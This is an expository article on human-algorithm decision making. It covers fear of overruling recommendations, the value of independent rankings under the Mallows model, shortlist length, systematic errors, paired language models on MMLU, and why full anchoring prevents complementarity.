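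This also helps explain why human adjustments can improve results. In a field experiment at a US chain selling car parts, summarized in the same special-issue introduction, letting people adjust the inputs to an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92 percent on average. Products with little sales history were among those that benefited most, as one would expect if the algorithm had less data on them.

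### When overruling is costly

The mistakes discussed so far come from what a person believes or whether she checks. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe someone who believes the right thing and follows the recommendation anyway. If a doctor wrongly sends a patient home against the software's advice, she may face an audit or a lawsuit that she would have avoided had the software recommended the same thing. Loss aversion could have the same effect without any audit. If she treats the recommended action as her starting point, a loss from departing from it will weigh more on her than an equal gain.

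Their model has two actions, a safe one and a risky one. Let the safe action be ordering a test and the risky one be sending the patient home. An unnecessary test costs *c*I and a missed illness costs *c*II. If *p* is the probability of illness, sending the patient home has an expected cost of *p* × *c*II, and testing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*I. The doctor should therefore test whenever *p* is above

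*p\** = *c*I ÷ (*c*I + *c*II)

If an unnecessary test counts as a loss of 1 and a missed illness as a loss of 9, a doctor should test when the risk of illness is above 10 percent. If missing an illness after the software recommended a test adds a personal loss of 10, her threshold after such a recommendation falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5 percent. Suppose she puts a patient's risk at 7 percent after considering everything, including any information in the recommendation. The personal loss does not change her estimate of the risk, but it leads her to test this patient, whom she would otherwise send home.

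A doctor can also face a personal penalty for ordering a test that the software advised against. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller, because an unnecessary test rarely leads to a lawsuit. The usual result would then be that doctors follow cautious recommendations too often.

One of their examples shows how many errors this can cause. Each patient has two independent scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and is ill if they add up to 1 or more. The doctor sees one score and the software sees the other. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule for either of them deciding alone is to test when their own score is above one half, which is wrong for about 25 percent of patients. Suppose the software gives its decision to the doctor as a recommendation. She should overrule a recommendation to test when her own score is below one quarter, and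 overrule a recommendation to send the patient home when hers is above three quarters. This reduces the error rate to 12.5 percent. But if the consequences for her of wrongly overruling the software are bad enough in both directions, she will practically always do what it recommends, and the error rate will go back to 25 percent.

So complementarity can disappear even though the doctor's beliefs are accurate and she has not anchored. If the software were less accurate than she is, she would do better with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, every rule for recommending one of the two actions leads to worse decisions than giving no recommendation.

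In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a doctor follows the software because she is anchored on its recommendation or because she is afraid to overrule it. An experiment could ask for her estimate of the risk as well as her decision. Anchoring should shift the estimate, while fear of overruling the software should shift only the decision. The distinction matters to a hospital because protecting doctors who overrule the software for good reasons would reduce the fear but probably do little about anchoring.

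McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the recommendations instead. Under certain assumptions, if people are somewhat too reluctant to overrule a recommendation to test, the software should make that recommendation less often. They also consider letting it return "don't know". If doctors have no extra aversion to mistakes after that response, there is always a way to use it so that the doctor and software together do at least as well as the better of the two alone. This is slightly weaker than complementarity, which requires them to do strictly better together.

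Many systems show a risk score with no explicit recommendation, but a doctor may still read a high score as an instruction to test. For these systems, McLaughlin and Spiess propose hiding scores near the threshold. Those scores give little information about which action is better, yet a score just above the threshold can still make the doctor afraid to send the patient home. Hiding them could only hurt a doctor without that fear, but a doctor who has it may make better use of her own knowledge, and that gain can outweigh the lost information. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) later applied a framework in which the algorithm can withhold its recommendation to an online experiment simulating a hiring task, and they argue that the framework can help designers achieve complementarity.

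## Two rankings and a shortlist: what independent judgment adds

To measure how much anchoring hurts the performance of Alice and the algorithm, we first need to know how well they would do without it. Donahue and colleagues work this out for a shortlist of k options out of n. In their unanchored case, Alice ranks all n options independently and then picks the shortlisted option she ranked highest, so the order of the shortlist doesn't influence her.

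We number the options from best to worst. For Alice, option 1 is the correct diagnosis, option 2 is the most plausible wrong one, and so on. Neither she nor the algorithm has access to these numbers.

### A model of imperfect rankings

An inversion is a pair of options in the wrong order. The ranking 1, 3, 2 has one inversion, because 3 comes before 2, and the ranking 3, 2, 1 has three. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, the probability of a ranking depends only on its number of inversions and is proportional to

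exp(−φ × inversions)

The accuracy parameter φ is a positive number. If φ is close to 0, all orders are about equally likely, and if it is large, the judge nearly always produces the correct order. Each extra inversion multiplies a ranking's probability by q = exp(−φ).

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, describe an equivalent process that is easier to picture. A judge compares the options two at a time and gets each comparison right with the same probability p. If the answers form a cycle (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1), the judge starts again. The resulting rankings have exactly the Mallows probabilities, with q = (1 − p)/p. When φ is 1, q is about 0.37 and p is about 73 percent.

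With three options there are six possible rankings:

| Ranking | Inversions | Weight | Probability when φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 48.6% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | q | 17.9% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | q | 17.9% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | q² | 6.6% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | q² | 6.6% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | q³ | 2.4% |

The weights add up to Z = 1 + 2q + 2q² + q³ = (1 + q)(1 + q + q²), and dividing each weight by Z gives its ranking's probability. A judge working alone is right when option 1 comes first, as in the top two rows. This has probability (1 + q)/Z = 1/(1 + q + q²), which is 66.5 percent when φ is 1.

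The randomness can represent differences between patients, even if the algorithm always gives the same answer to the same question. A fixed program will still order the diagnoses well for some patients and badly for others.

### Three diagnoses, two on the shortlist

Suppose Alice and the algorithm both have a φ of 1, and the algorithm shows her the top two of the three diagnoses in its ranking. For example, it shows her 1 and 2 if its ranking is 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3. Alice prefers 1 to 2 in three of her possible rankings (1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; and 3, 1, 2), which together have a probability of 73.1 percent. She prefers 1 to 3 with a probability of 84.4 percent.

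| Shortlist | Probability of this shortlist | Probability that Alice picks 1 from it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 66.5% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| 1 and 3 | 24.5% | 84.4% | 20.7% |
| 2 and 3 | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |

The pair is therefore right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for either of them alone. For any φ that they share, the probability is

[(1 + q)(1 + q + q²) + (q + q²)(1 + 2q)] ÷ Z² = (1 + 3q + 5q² + 3q³) ÷ Z²

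This is complementarity, although Alice is no better than the algorithm and has no special knowledge of any patient. She contributes only a second list, whose errors are independent of the algorithm's.

The whole gain comes from the second row. When the algorithm's top two include option 1, it ranks option 1 first 73.1 percent of the time, whichever the other option is, because swapping two neighbours always changes the number of inversions by one. Alice also chooses correctly 73.1 percent of the time when the other option is 2, but she does better when it is 3, at 84.4 percent. If the algorithm's top two are the best and worst diagnoses, it has already made a substantial mistake with this patient, so its order of the two deserves less trust than a fresh opinion.

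With three options, adding a second judge of equal accuracy raises the chance of being right by at most 2.9 percentage points, whatever the value of φ. If φ is 0.5, the pair is right 53.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for each judge alone. If φ is 2, the pair is right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for each alone.

### The best possible use of two lists

Alice never tells the algorithm her full ranking, and she ignores the order of the shortlist, so the pair might seem to waste much of the information in their rankings. To check, suppose a computer received both complete rankings and had to name the option most likely to be best.

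If every possible order is equally likely beforehand to be the true one, the computer can use a method that Procaccia and colleagues trace to Young and, two centuries earlier, to Condorcet. For each option, it takes every order that puts that option first, calculates how probable the two lists would be if that order were true, and adds up these probabilities. It then chooses the option with the largest total.

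Suppose the algorithm's list is a, b, c and Alice's is b, c, a. If the true order were a, b, c, the algorithm's list would have no inversions and Alice's would have two, giving q². If it were a, c, b, the lists would have one and three inversions, giving q⁴. The total for a is q² + q⁴. The two orders with b first give q² each, so the total for b is 2q². Because q is less than 1, b has the larger total and is the better choice.

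The next table gives the totals for each ranking Alice could have when the algorithm's ranking is a, b, c and its shortlist is therefore a and b.

| Alice's list | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Best choice | Alice's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 + q² | q² + q⁴ | q⁴ + q⁶ | a | a |
| a, c, b | 2q | q³ + q⁵ | q³ + q⁵ | a | a |
| c, a, b | 2q² | 2q⁴ | q² + q⁴ | a | a |
| b, c, a | q² + q⁴ | 2q² | 2q⁴ | b | b |
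| b, a, c | q + q³ | q + q³ | 2q⁵ | a or b | b |
| c, b, a | 2q³ | 2q³ | 2q³ | any | b |

Alice's pick is a best choice in every row. The computer's chance of success is the sum of each row's largest total divided by Z², which is again (1 + 3q + 5q² + 3q³)/Z², or 69.3 percent when φ is 1.

So with three options and equally accurate judges, Alice gains nothing from knowing how the algorithm ranked the two diagnoses. If she forms her own ranking and then shifts it toward the algorithm's, she can at best leave the pair's accuracy unchanged. A shift large enough to change her pick in the fourth row, where b is strictly better, discards useful information.

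With more options, the shortlist itself can discard information. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when rankings are noisy enough, the option most likely to be best is the one with the most total points, where each list gives 0 points to its last option, 1 to the one above it, and so on. Suppose the algorithm's list is a, b, c, d and Alice's is c, d, b, a. Option c has four points, a and b have three each, and d has two. But if the algorithm shows only its top two, a and b, Alice can't pick c.

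### Good events and bad events

Donahue and her co-authors prove in their Theorem 1 that the pair beats both of its members whenever there are more than two options, the two judges have the same φ, and the shortlist has two options. The proof compares *good events*, in which the pair picks the best option but the algorithm alone would not have, with *bad events*, in which the algorithm alone would have picked it but the pair does not. The pair beats the algorithm if good events are more likely in total than bad ones.

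The paper pairs each good event with one bad event by swapping the wrong option that the algorithm ranked first with option 1, the correct option, on both lists. In its example, the algorithm's list is 3, 1, 2 and Alice's is 2, 1, 3. The algorithm shows her 3 and 1, and she picks 1. Swapping 1 and 3 changes the algorithm's list to 1, 3, 2 and Alice's to 2, 3, 1. The shortlist still contains 1 and 3, but Alice now picks 3, whereas the algorithm alone would have picked 1.

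In the good event of this example, Alice and the algorithm each ranked a wrong diagnosis first, but together they reached the correct one. The algorithm's shortlist left out her first choice, and she rejected the algorithm's. This could not happen if the algorithm gave a single recommendation and Alice chose between that and her own first choice. When φ is 1, the shortlist leads to a correct diagnosis in this way for about 2.4 percent of patients.

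When the shortlist has two options, the algorithm's list in a good event must rank some wrong option first and option 1 second. Swapping them gives the algorithm's list in the bad event, which has exactly one fewer inversion and is therefore more likely by a factor of 1/q.

Alice picked option 1, so it is above the wrong option on her list, say by d places. The exchange moves option 1 down past d worse options, which adds d inversions. It also moves the wrong option up past the d − 1 options in between, which removes at most d − 1 inversions. Alice's list in the bad event therefore has at least one more inversion than her list in the good event, so its probability is at most q times as large.

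If the two judges have the same φ, these factors at least cancel, so no bad event is more likely than the good event it is matched with. The pair does strictly better if the good event is more likely in at least one match.

With three options there are six matches, and in five of them the good and bad events are equally likely. In the sixth, the algorithm's list is 3, 1, 2 and Alice's is 1, 2, 3, which makes two inversions in total. The exchange turns these lists into 1, 3, 2 and 3, 2, 1, which have four inversions. The good event is therefore 1/q² times as likely as the bad one, or about seven times as likely when φ is 1. The entire gain comes from this match and equals (q² − q⁴)/Z², or 2.8 percentage points when φ is 1.

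By the same reasoning, the pair beats the algorithm whenever Alice is more accurate than the algorithm, because an extra inversion on her list then counts for more than an extra inversion on the algorithm's. But the pair also has to beat Alice, and the argument doesn't show whether it does.

### How long the shortlist should be

The proof works only for a shortlist of exactly two. With a longer one, option 1 could be third or lower on the algorithm's list, and swapping it with the first option on that list could remove several inversions. Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers extend the result to any shortlist that has at least two options and omits at least one. They are *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) and *Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making* (Shahkar, Song and colleagues).

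The second paper uses a different argument. Let S(k) = 1 + q + … + q^(k−1), so that a judge alone is right with probability 1/S(n). The algorithm's shortlist contains the best option with probability S(k)/S(n). If Alice made a fresh Mallows ranking of only the k options on the shortlist, she would pick the best option with probability 1/S(k) if the best option is on it. The product of these probabilities is 1/S(n), the same as for a judge alone. But Alice ranks all n options, and Shahkar and colleagues prove that this gives her a better chance of placing the best option above the others on the shortlist.

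For five options and a φ of 1, the formulas give these results:

| Options shown | Best option is among them | Alice then picks it | Pair is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 100% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 87.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 95.7% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 63.6% | 63.6% |

A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but it also gives Alice more wrong options to choose from. Here, the second effect outweighs the first from the third option on. The gain is 4.4 points with two options and smaller with three.

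### When one judge is better than the other

In practice, there is no reason to expect the human and the algorithm to be equally accurate. For three options and a shortlist of two, Donahue and her co-authors derive one inequality for when the pair beats the human and another for when it beats the algorithm. If Alice is right 66.5 percent of the time alone, both hold only when the algorithm's accuracy is between about 58.7 and 70.4 percent. Below that range, the pair does no better than Alice because the algorithm leaves the correct diagnosis off the shortlist too often. Above it, Alice replaces too many of the algorithm's correct answers with wrong ones.

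The range is lopsided, since an algorithm can be almost 8 points worse than Alice and still help her, but one that is 4 points better should work alone. The researchers prove that, with three options, there is always some lopsidedness like this. However accurate the human is, some less accurate algorithm will help her. A more accurate algorithm benefits from working with her only if its lead is small.

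It matters more for the person making the final choice to be accurate. Suppose one judge is right 66.5 percent of the time and the other 71.8 percent. If the better one makes the final choice, the pair is right 72.8 percent of the time and beats both. If the better one draws up the shortlist, the pair is right only 70.8 percent of the time, which is worse than the better judge alone. (The printed wording of this result, Lemma 4, has the two roles the wrong way round. The proof favours giving the final choice to the more accurate judge, and so does Donahue's plain-language summary of the paper.)

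When φ is 1, making Alice perfect would help the pair more than making the algorithm perfect. The algorithm already includes the correct diagnosis in its top two 91 percent of the time, so improving it can't raise that rate much. A perfect algorithm would always show options 1 and 2, but Alice would pick the right one only 73.1 percent of the time. If Alice were perfect and the algorithm unchanged, the pair would be right 91 percent of the time.

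This is discouraging for tasks where algorithms are very accurate. If an algorithm is right 95 percent of the time, a person would have to be right at least 94.8 percent of the time alone for the pair to do better than the algorithm. That figure comes from a very simple model with three options, so it shouldn't be taken literally, but the amount by which a person can be less accurate than the algorithm and still help shrinks toward zero as the algorithm approaches perfection.

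Part of the problem is that Alice ignores the order of the shortlist. This did not reduce their accuracy when she and the algorithm were equally accurate, but the order becomes useful when the algorithm is more accurate. Suppose Alice knows the order given by the algorithm that is right 71.8 percent of the time. By the same calculation, her best strategy is to accept its first choice unless her own list has its second choice at the top and its first choice at the bottom. The pair would then be right 73.2 percent of the time, instead of 70.8. Alice is therefore justified in moving some way toward the algorithm's order, and only moving further than that would count as anchoring.

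But once the algorithm is right more than about 77 percent of the time, its first choice is the best answer whatever Alice's list looks like, so Alice, who is right 66.5 percent of the time, can add nothing. This assumes she is equally reliable for every patient. A doctor who knows something decisive about a few patients, and knows which ones they are, could still improve on a much better algorithm, as the shop manager did in the weeks with a festival.

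### A different kind of noise

The Mallows model treats every pair of neighbours alike, so telling the best option from the second best is as hard as telling the fourth from the fifth. In real problems, some options are nearly tied and others are far apart. To see whether this matters, Donahue and her co-authors ran simulations with a *random utility model*. In this model, each option has a true value, and each judge sees that value plus a random error, which tends to be smaller for more accurate judges, and ranks the options by what they see.

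In simulations with ten options and a shortlist of two, the human-algorithm pair outperformed both of its members whenever the two were equally accurate. When their accuracy differed, the pair could still outperform both with a larger gap if the human was the more accurate one. Both results match those for the Mallows model, although there could be exceptions at untested settings.

### Mistakes that differ

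So far, both judges have made only random errors, and the true order has been each judge's most likely ranking. Real judges also make systematic mistakes. A doctor trained in one region may habitually suspect a disease that is common there, and an algorithm may over-diagnose whatever was common in its training data. The two later papers allow for this by letting each judge's rankings centre on an order that may be wrong.

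Shahkar and colleagues give an example with three options, of which option 1 is correct. The first judge ranks them 1, 3, 2 with a probability of 90 percent and 3, 1, 2 otherwise. The second judge ranks them 1, 2, 3 with a probability of 80 percent and 2, 1, 3 otherwise. If the first judge shortlists two options, they are always 1 and 3. The second judge's only possible mistake is choosing option 2, which is never on the shortlist, so the second judge always chooses option 1. The judges are therefore always right together, though alone they are right 90 and 80 percent of the time.

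More generally, both papers find that disagreement between the algorithm and the human helps when it is about the order of the wrong options and hurts when it is about where the best option belongs. The formulas above show how large these effects are. If Alice's usual order is the true one, 1, 2, 3, and both judges have a φ of 1, Alice alone is right 66.5 percent of the time.

| Algorithm's usual order | Algorithm alone | Pair |
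|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 24.5% | 62.7% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 24.5% | 56.2% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9.0% | 27.2% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9.0% | 25.5% |

The best partner for Alice puts the correct diagnosis first and ranks the others in the reverse of her order. It most often shows her diagnoses 1 and 3, which she can tell apart more easily than 1 and 2. (The earlier ceiling of 69.3 percent applied to two lists centred on the same order.) Song and colleagues prove that this reversed order is best for any number of options when only the best option has any value. The worst partner puts the correct diagnosis last and keeps the others in Alice's order.

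An algorithm and a person who are both systematically wrong can still do better together than alone. Suppose option 1 is correct, but the algorithm usually ranks the options 3, 1, 2 and Alice usually ranks them 2, 1, 3. Each is right only 24.5 percent of the time alone, but together they are right 51.1 percent of the time. Option 2, which Alice wrongly favours, seldom reaches the shortlist, and when option 3 does, she usually rejects it. If both had favoured option 2, the pair would have been right 24.5 percent of the time, the same as either alone.

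Shahkar and colleagues prove that such pairs always do better than either member alone if both judges usually rank the same number of wrong options above the best one and have none of these wrong options in common. Their proof for the Mallows model covers the case where each judge makes one such mistake and the shortlist has two options. For more mistakes per judge, they use the Plackett–Luce model, in which a judge fills the ranking from the top, choosing each option with a probability proportional to its weight.

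The numbers of mistakes need to match because a judge whose usual order contains an extra mistake can make the pair less accurate than the other judge alone. If the algorithm's usual order is correct but Alice's is 2, 1, 3, the pair is right only 35.8 percent of the time, while the algorithm alone would be right 66.5 percent of the time. The pair does worse because the algorithm usually shows Alice both the correct diagnosis and the one she habitually mistakes for it.

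Two judges who tend to make the same mistake can still gain from working together. With more than three options and a shortlist of two, they gain if the order they both usually give puts the best option second. They lose if it puts the best option in one of the last two places, since the second judge then mostly confirms the first one's error.

The advantage of disagreeing about the other options also depends on those options being worthless. A wrong diagnosis may be worthless, but a driver who takes the second-fastest route loses only a few minutes. Song and colleagues find that disagreement over options nearly as good as the best one tends to hurt, especially if the human's judgment is very noisy. Disagreement helps when the best option is worth far more than the two in dispute, the human is reasonably accurate, and the two disputed options are some distance apart in her ranking.

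### Tests with language models

To see whether these patterns appear outside the formulas, Shahkar and colleagues tested six open language models from the Llama, Mistral, Nemotron and Phi families on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions at high-school and college level. For each question, one model eliminated an answer and a second chose from the remaining three. No people took part, so human anchoring didn't arise.

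The researchers first paired each model with itself by taking two independent samples of its answers. The more often a model ranked the correct answer first or second in a subject, the larger the share of questions on which a second sample helped (correlation 0.89). But the effect on overall accuracy ranged only from a loss of about 0.5 percentage points to a gain of about 0.8.

They then paired different models on questions where both gave the correct answer a similar probability. The pairs tended to gain when both models ranked the correct answer first or when the two ranked different wrong answers first, and to lose when both ranked the same wrong answer first. This is roughly what the theory predicts.

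Across all the questions, however, most pairs did worse than their better member. The exceptions were mainly pairs with similar accuracy in which the better model made the final choice. So a second judge can help, but the benefit is easily lost, even when neither judge has seen the other's answer.

The researchers calculated these results rather than having models choose from a shortlist. They used each model's probabilities for the four answers and assumed that removing one answer would not change the relative probabilities of the others. They call this assumption "almost certainly incorrect", since language models respond even to trivial changes in a question's wording or layout. They accepted it to keep the number of calculations manageable and to isolate the effect of different errors.

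All the theoretical results assume that Alice treats the shortlist as an unordered set. Song and colleagues say this is almost certainly untrue in practice, because people tend to favour whatever is at the top of a list. If the algorithm's order influences her, the advantage of good events over bad ones is no longer guaranteed.

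## Why a fully anchored human cannot improve on the algorithm

Donahue's plain-language summary compares a shortlist to search results, which most of us read from the first link down. If Alice reads the shortlist the same way, her ranking depends partly on the algorithm's. Donahue and colleagues add this influence to the Mallows model and prove that when Alice is fully anchored, she and the algorithm together are less accurate than the algorithm alone.

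### The anchor weight

Without anchoring, each inversion relative to the true order made a ranking of Alice's less likely. The anchored model also counts inversions relative to the order that the algorithm produced for this patient. The anchor weight *w*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two counts:

distance = (1 − *w*) × inversions against the truth + *w* × inversions against the algorithm's order

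The probability of a ranking is then proportional to exp(−φ × distance), where φ is Alice's accuracy parameter. If *w* is 0, the algorithm's order has no effect, and Alice judges independently as before. If *w* is 1, the true order no longer appears in the formula, so nothing Alice learned from talking to the patient affects her choice. She treats the algorithm's order as if it were the true one and adds random errors of her own.

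Suppose the algorithm ranks three diagnoses 2, 1, 3, so its only mistake is to put the best wrong diagnosis ahead of the correct one. For Alice, the ranking 1, 2, 3 has no inversions against the truth and one against the algorithm, so its distance is *w*. The ranking 2, 1, 3 has a distance of 1 − *w*. If *w* is 0.25, the correct ranking is closer and therefore more likely. If *w* is 0.5, the two are equally likely, and above 0.5 Alice is more likely to repeat the algorithm's mistake than to correct it. Her chance of preferring 1 to 2 is

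1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(1 − 2*w*)φ))

When φ is 1, this falls from 73.1 percent with no anchoring to 62.2 percent at a weight of 0.25, 50 percent at 0.5 and 26.9 percent at 1.

Donahue and colleagues define anchoring in the random utility model too, where Alice ranks options by their true values plus random errors. Let μi be the true value of option i, and suppose the algorithm ranks it in place j. An anchored Alice sees a random error around

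*w*μj + (1 − *w*)μi

instead of around μi. In other words, her impression of an option shifts toward the value that an option in that place ought to have. (One passage in the 2024 version of the paper has μi in both terms, which would make *w* irrelevant. A later passage has the formula right.)

For example, suppose the correct diagnosis has a value of 0.5 and every wrong one has a value of 0.1. The algorithm ranks a wrong diagnosis first and the correct one second. With a weight of 0.25, Alice's impressions centre on 0.2 for the wrong diagnosis and 0.4 for the correct one, so she can still tell them apart, though less easily. With a weight of 0.5, both centre on 0.3. With a weight of 1, her impressions centre on 0.5 for the wrong diagnosis and 0.1 for the correct one.

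### The theorem and a short proof

According to Theorem 2 of the paper (Theorem 1 in an earlier version), under full anchoring in the Mallows model, the pair is strictly less likely to pick the best option than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is and however many options the algorithm shows. As worded, the theorem applies to any shortlist that omits at least one option, but the shortlist must also contain at least two, because with only one the pair always makes the same choice as the algorithm.

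There is a shorter proof than the one in the paper. A fully anchored Alice responds only to an option's place on the list. She takes the option in second place equally often whether it is the correct diagnosis or a hopeless one. Let a1, a2, …, ak be her chances of choosing each place on the shortlist, which add up to 1. Let p1, p2, …, pk be the chances that the correct diagnosis is in each place. The pair is then right with probability

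a1p1 + a2p2 + … + akpk

The pair's accuracy is a weighted average of the p's, so it can't be higher than the largest of them. The largest is p1, because the algorithm is more likely to put the correct diagnosis first than in any other place. Since p1 is the algorithm's accuracy, the pair can at best be as accurate as the algorithm alone.

To see why the pair falls strictly short, we can subtract the average from p1. The loss is

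a2(p1 − p2) + a3(p1 − p3) + … + ak(p1 − pk)

Each term is the chance that Alice takes a lower place, multiplied by how much less likely that place is to hold the correct diagnosis. Song and colleagues give the formula for the chance that place i holds the correct diagnosis in the Mallows model, where pi is proportional to exp(−φ(i − 1)) and φ is the algorithm's parameter. Each place is therefore less likely to be correct than the one above it. In this model, Alice also has some chance of taking each place on the list, so the loss is always greater than zero.

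In the running example, there are three diagnoses, the shortlist has two, and both judges have a φ of 1. The algorithm puts the correct diagnosis first for 66.5 percent of patients and second for 24.5 percent. A fully anchored Alice takes the first place 73.1 percent of the time and the second place 26.9 percent of the time. The pair is right with probability

0.731 × 66.5% + 0.269 × 24.5% = 55.2%

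For any φ they share, the formula is (1 + q²)/Z, with q and Z as before. Anchoring therefore turns a 2.8-point gain over either judge's solo 66.5 percent into an 11.3-point loss.

The pair is less accurate than either member alone because the errors accumulate. The algorithm's list is already an imperfect copy of the true order, and Alice adds her own errors when she bases her ranking on that list.

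### The proof by swapping options

Donahue and colleagues prove the theorem with the same swap as in the unanchored case. The swap exchanges the correct option and the algorithm's first choice on both lists, which turns a good event into a bad one.

The swap always reduces the number of inversions in the algorithm's list. Suppose the correct option was in place i. Moving it to the top takes it past i − 1 worse options and removes i − 1 inversions. The wrong option then moves down from second place to place i, past i − 2 options, which adds at most i − 2 inversions. So the algorithm's list in the bad event has at least one fewer inversion, which makes it more likely.

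Without anchoring, Alice's list compensated for this, because the swap moved the correct option down her list and added inversions against the truth. With full anchoring, only inversions against the algorithm's list count. Swapping the same two options on both lists only exchanges their names, so the number of pairs on which the lists disagree stays the same. Alice's part of the bad event is therefore exactly as likely as before the swap, while the algorithm's part is more likely. Every bad event is more likely than its matching good event, so Alice and the algorithm together do worse than the algorithm alone.

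The match that produced the whole gain in the unanchored example shows the difference.

| | Algorithm's list | Alice's list | Algorithm's inversions against the truth | Alice's inversions against the truth | Alice's inversions against the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good event | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bad event | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

An unanchored Alice is very unlikely to produce the ranking 3, 2, 1, so the good event is about seven times as likely as the bad one. A fully anchored Alice is as likely to turn 1, 3, 2 into 3, 2, 1 as to turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and the bad event is about 2.7 times as likely as the good one.

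The proof assumes that Alice anchors on the algorithm's complete ranking, although in practice she sees only the shortlist. Donahue and colleagues note that the proof works equally well if she anchors only on the options she sees.

### Copying and slipping

Complementarity is impossible for a fully anchored human, but how much accuracy the pair loses depends on how closely she follows the list. If she always takes the first option, the pair is exactly as accurate as the algorithm, so the hospital wastes her time but makes no additional mistakes. In the model, she sometimes departs from the list at random, which makes the pair less accurate than the algorithm.

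*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a judge with a higher accuracy parameter φ is more likely to put any two options in the right order. For a fully anchored judge, the "right" order is the algorithm's, so a higher φ makes her copy the algorithm more faithfully. If she had judged independently, the same φ would have made her a better doctor.

Here is what happens when doctors of different ability fully anchor on an algorithm that is right 66.5 percent of the time, again with three diagnoses and a shortlist of two:

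| Alice's φ | Alice alone | She takes the algorithm's first choice | Fully anchored pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 62.2% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 73.1% | 55.2% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 88.1% | 61.5% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 95.3% | 64.5% |
| No random error | 100% | 100% | 66.5% |

In the fourth row, a doctor who would diagnose 95 percent of patients correctly on her own gets only 64.5 percent right, because she uses her precision to reproduce the algorithm's mediocre list. Even a doctor who made no mistakes on her own would only match the algorithm.

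A hospital could not distinguish an anchored Alice from an independent one just by counting how often she departs from the algorithm's first choice. When both judges have a φ of 1, an independent Alice departs from it for 38 percent of patients and a fully anchored Alice for 27 percent. The accuracy of those departures differs much more. The independent Alice is right in 49 percent of hers, and the algorithm's first choice would have been right in 42 percent. The fully anchored Alice is right in 24.5 percent of hers, and the first choice would have been right in 66.5 percent. The anchored Alice's departures have nothing to do with the patient, so the algorithm is as accurate on those patients as on the rest.

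### Better than the human alone

The theorem compares the pair with the algorithm, so the pair can still do better than the human alone, which is called augmentation. Suppose the algorithm has a φ of 3 and is right 95.0 percent of the time, while Alice's φ is still 1. If she fully anchors on its list, the pair is right 70.7 percent of the time. That is 4.2 percentage points better than her 66.5 percent alone, but 24.3 points worse than the algorithm.

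The improvement comes entirely from the algorithm, and the hospital gives up most of what the algorithm could provide.

With three diagnoses and a shortlist of two, a fully anchored pair beats the human alone exactly when the algorithm's φ is more than twice the human's. (If it is exactly twice the human's, the pair's formula simplifies to the formula for the human's accuracy alone, as in the first row of the last table.) If Alice is right 66.5 percent of the time on her own, full anchoring on an algorithm that is right less than 86.7 percent of the time leaves her worse off than if she had never seen the list.

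Anchoring accounts for only a small part of the loss in the example with the 95 percent algorithm. An independent Alice working with that algorithm would be right 73.5 percent of the time, 2.8 points more than an anchored Alice. Most of the loss comes from letting a much less accurate judge make the final choice without using the order of the list. The model also overstates the loss for an anchored doctor. In the model, she would take even a perfect algorithm's second choice for 27 percent of patients, although she treats its order as the truth. A real doctor who trusted the list that much would probably follow it more closely.

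### Partial anchoring

Full anchoring is an extreme assumption, and most people presumably keep some of their own judgment. The theorem doesn't cover them, but for three options we can calculate the pair's accuracy at any anchor weight by going through every combination of rankings. In the next table, both judges again have a φ of 1. Out of 100 patients, the algorithm alone would get 66.5 right. Alice then corrects some of its errors and changes some of its correct answers to wrong ones.

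| Anchor weight | Errors Alice corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Pair is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 69.3 |
| 0.25 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 66.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 62.4 |
| 0.75 | 9.5 | 17.4 | 58.6 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 17.9 | 55.2 |

The advantage over working alone disappears at an anchor weight of about 0.22. Such a small weight is enough because the independent Alice corrected only slightly more answers than she spoiled, 18.6 against 15.9 per 100 patients, so losing three corrections cancels the benefit.

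Nearly all the harm comes from Alice making fewer corrections. Her corrections fall by about two thirds between no anchoring and full anchoring, while the number of correct answers she spoils hardly changes. In the model, an anchored Alice spoils slightly more correct answers, even though the algorithm is drawing her toward them. For example, when the algorithm ranks the diagnoses 1, 3, 2, an independent Alice can easily tell that 3 is much worse than 1, but an anchored Alice gives 3 some credit for being ranked second.

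This happens because a higher *w* changes the order that Alice's rankings centre on without making them less random. If she also became less random as she became more anchored, she would spoil fewer correct answers, and full anchoring would bring her close to copying the algorithm. The pair would then approach the algorithm's 66.5 percent instead of 55.2 percent. She would still stop correcting the algorithm's mistakes, which is the only way she could take the pair above 66.5 percent.

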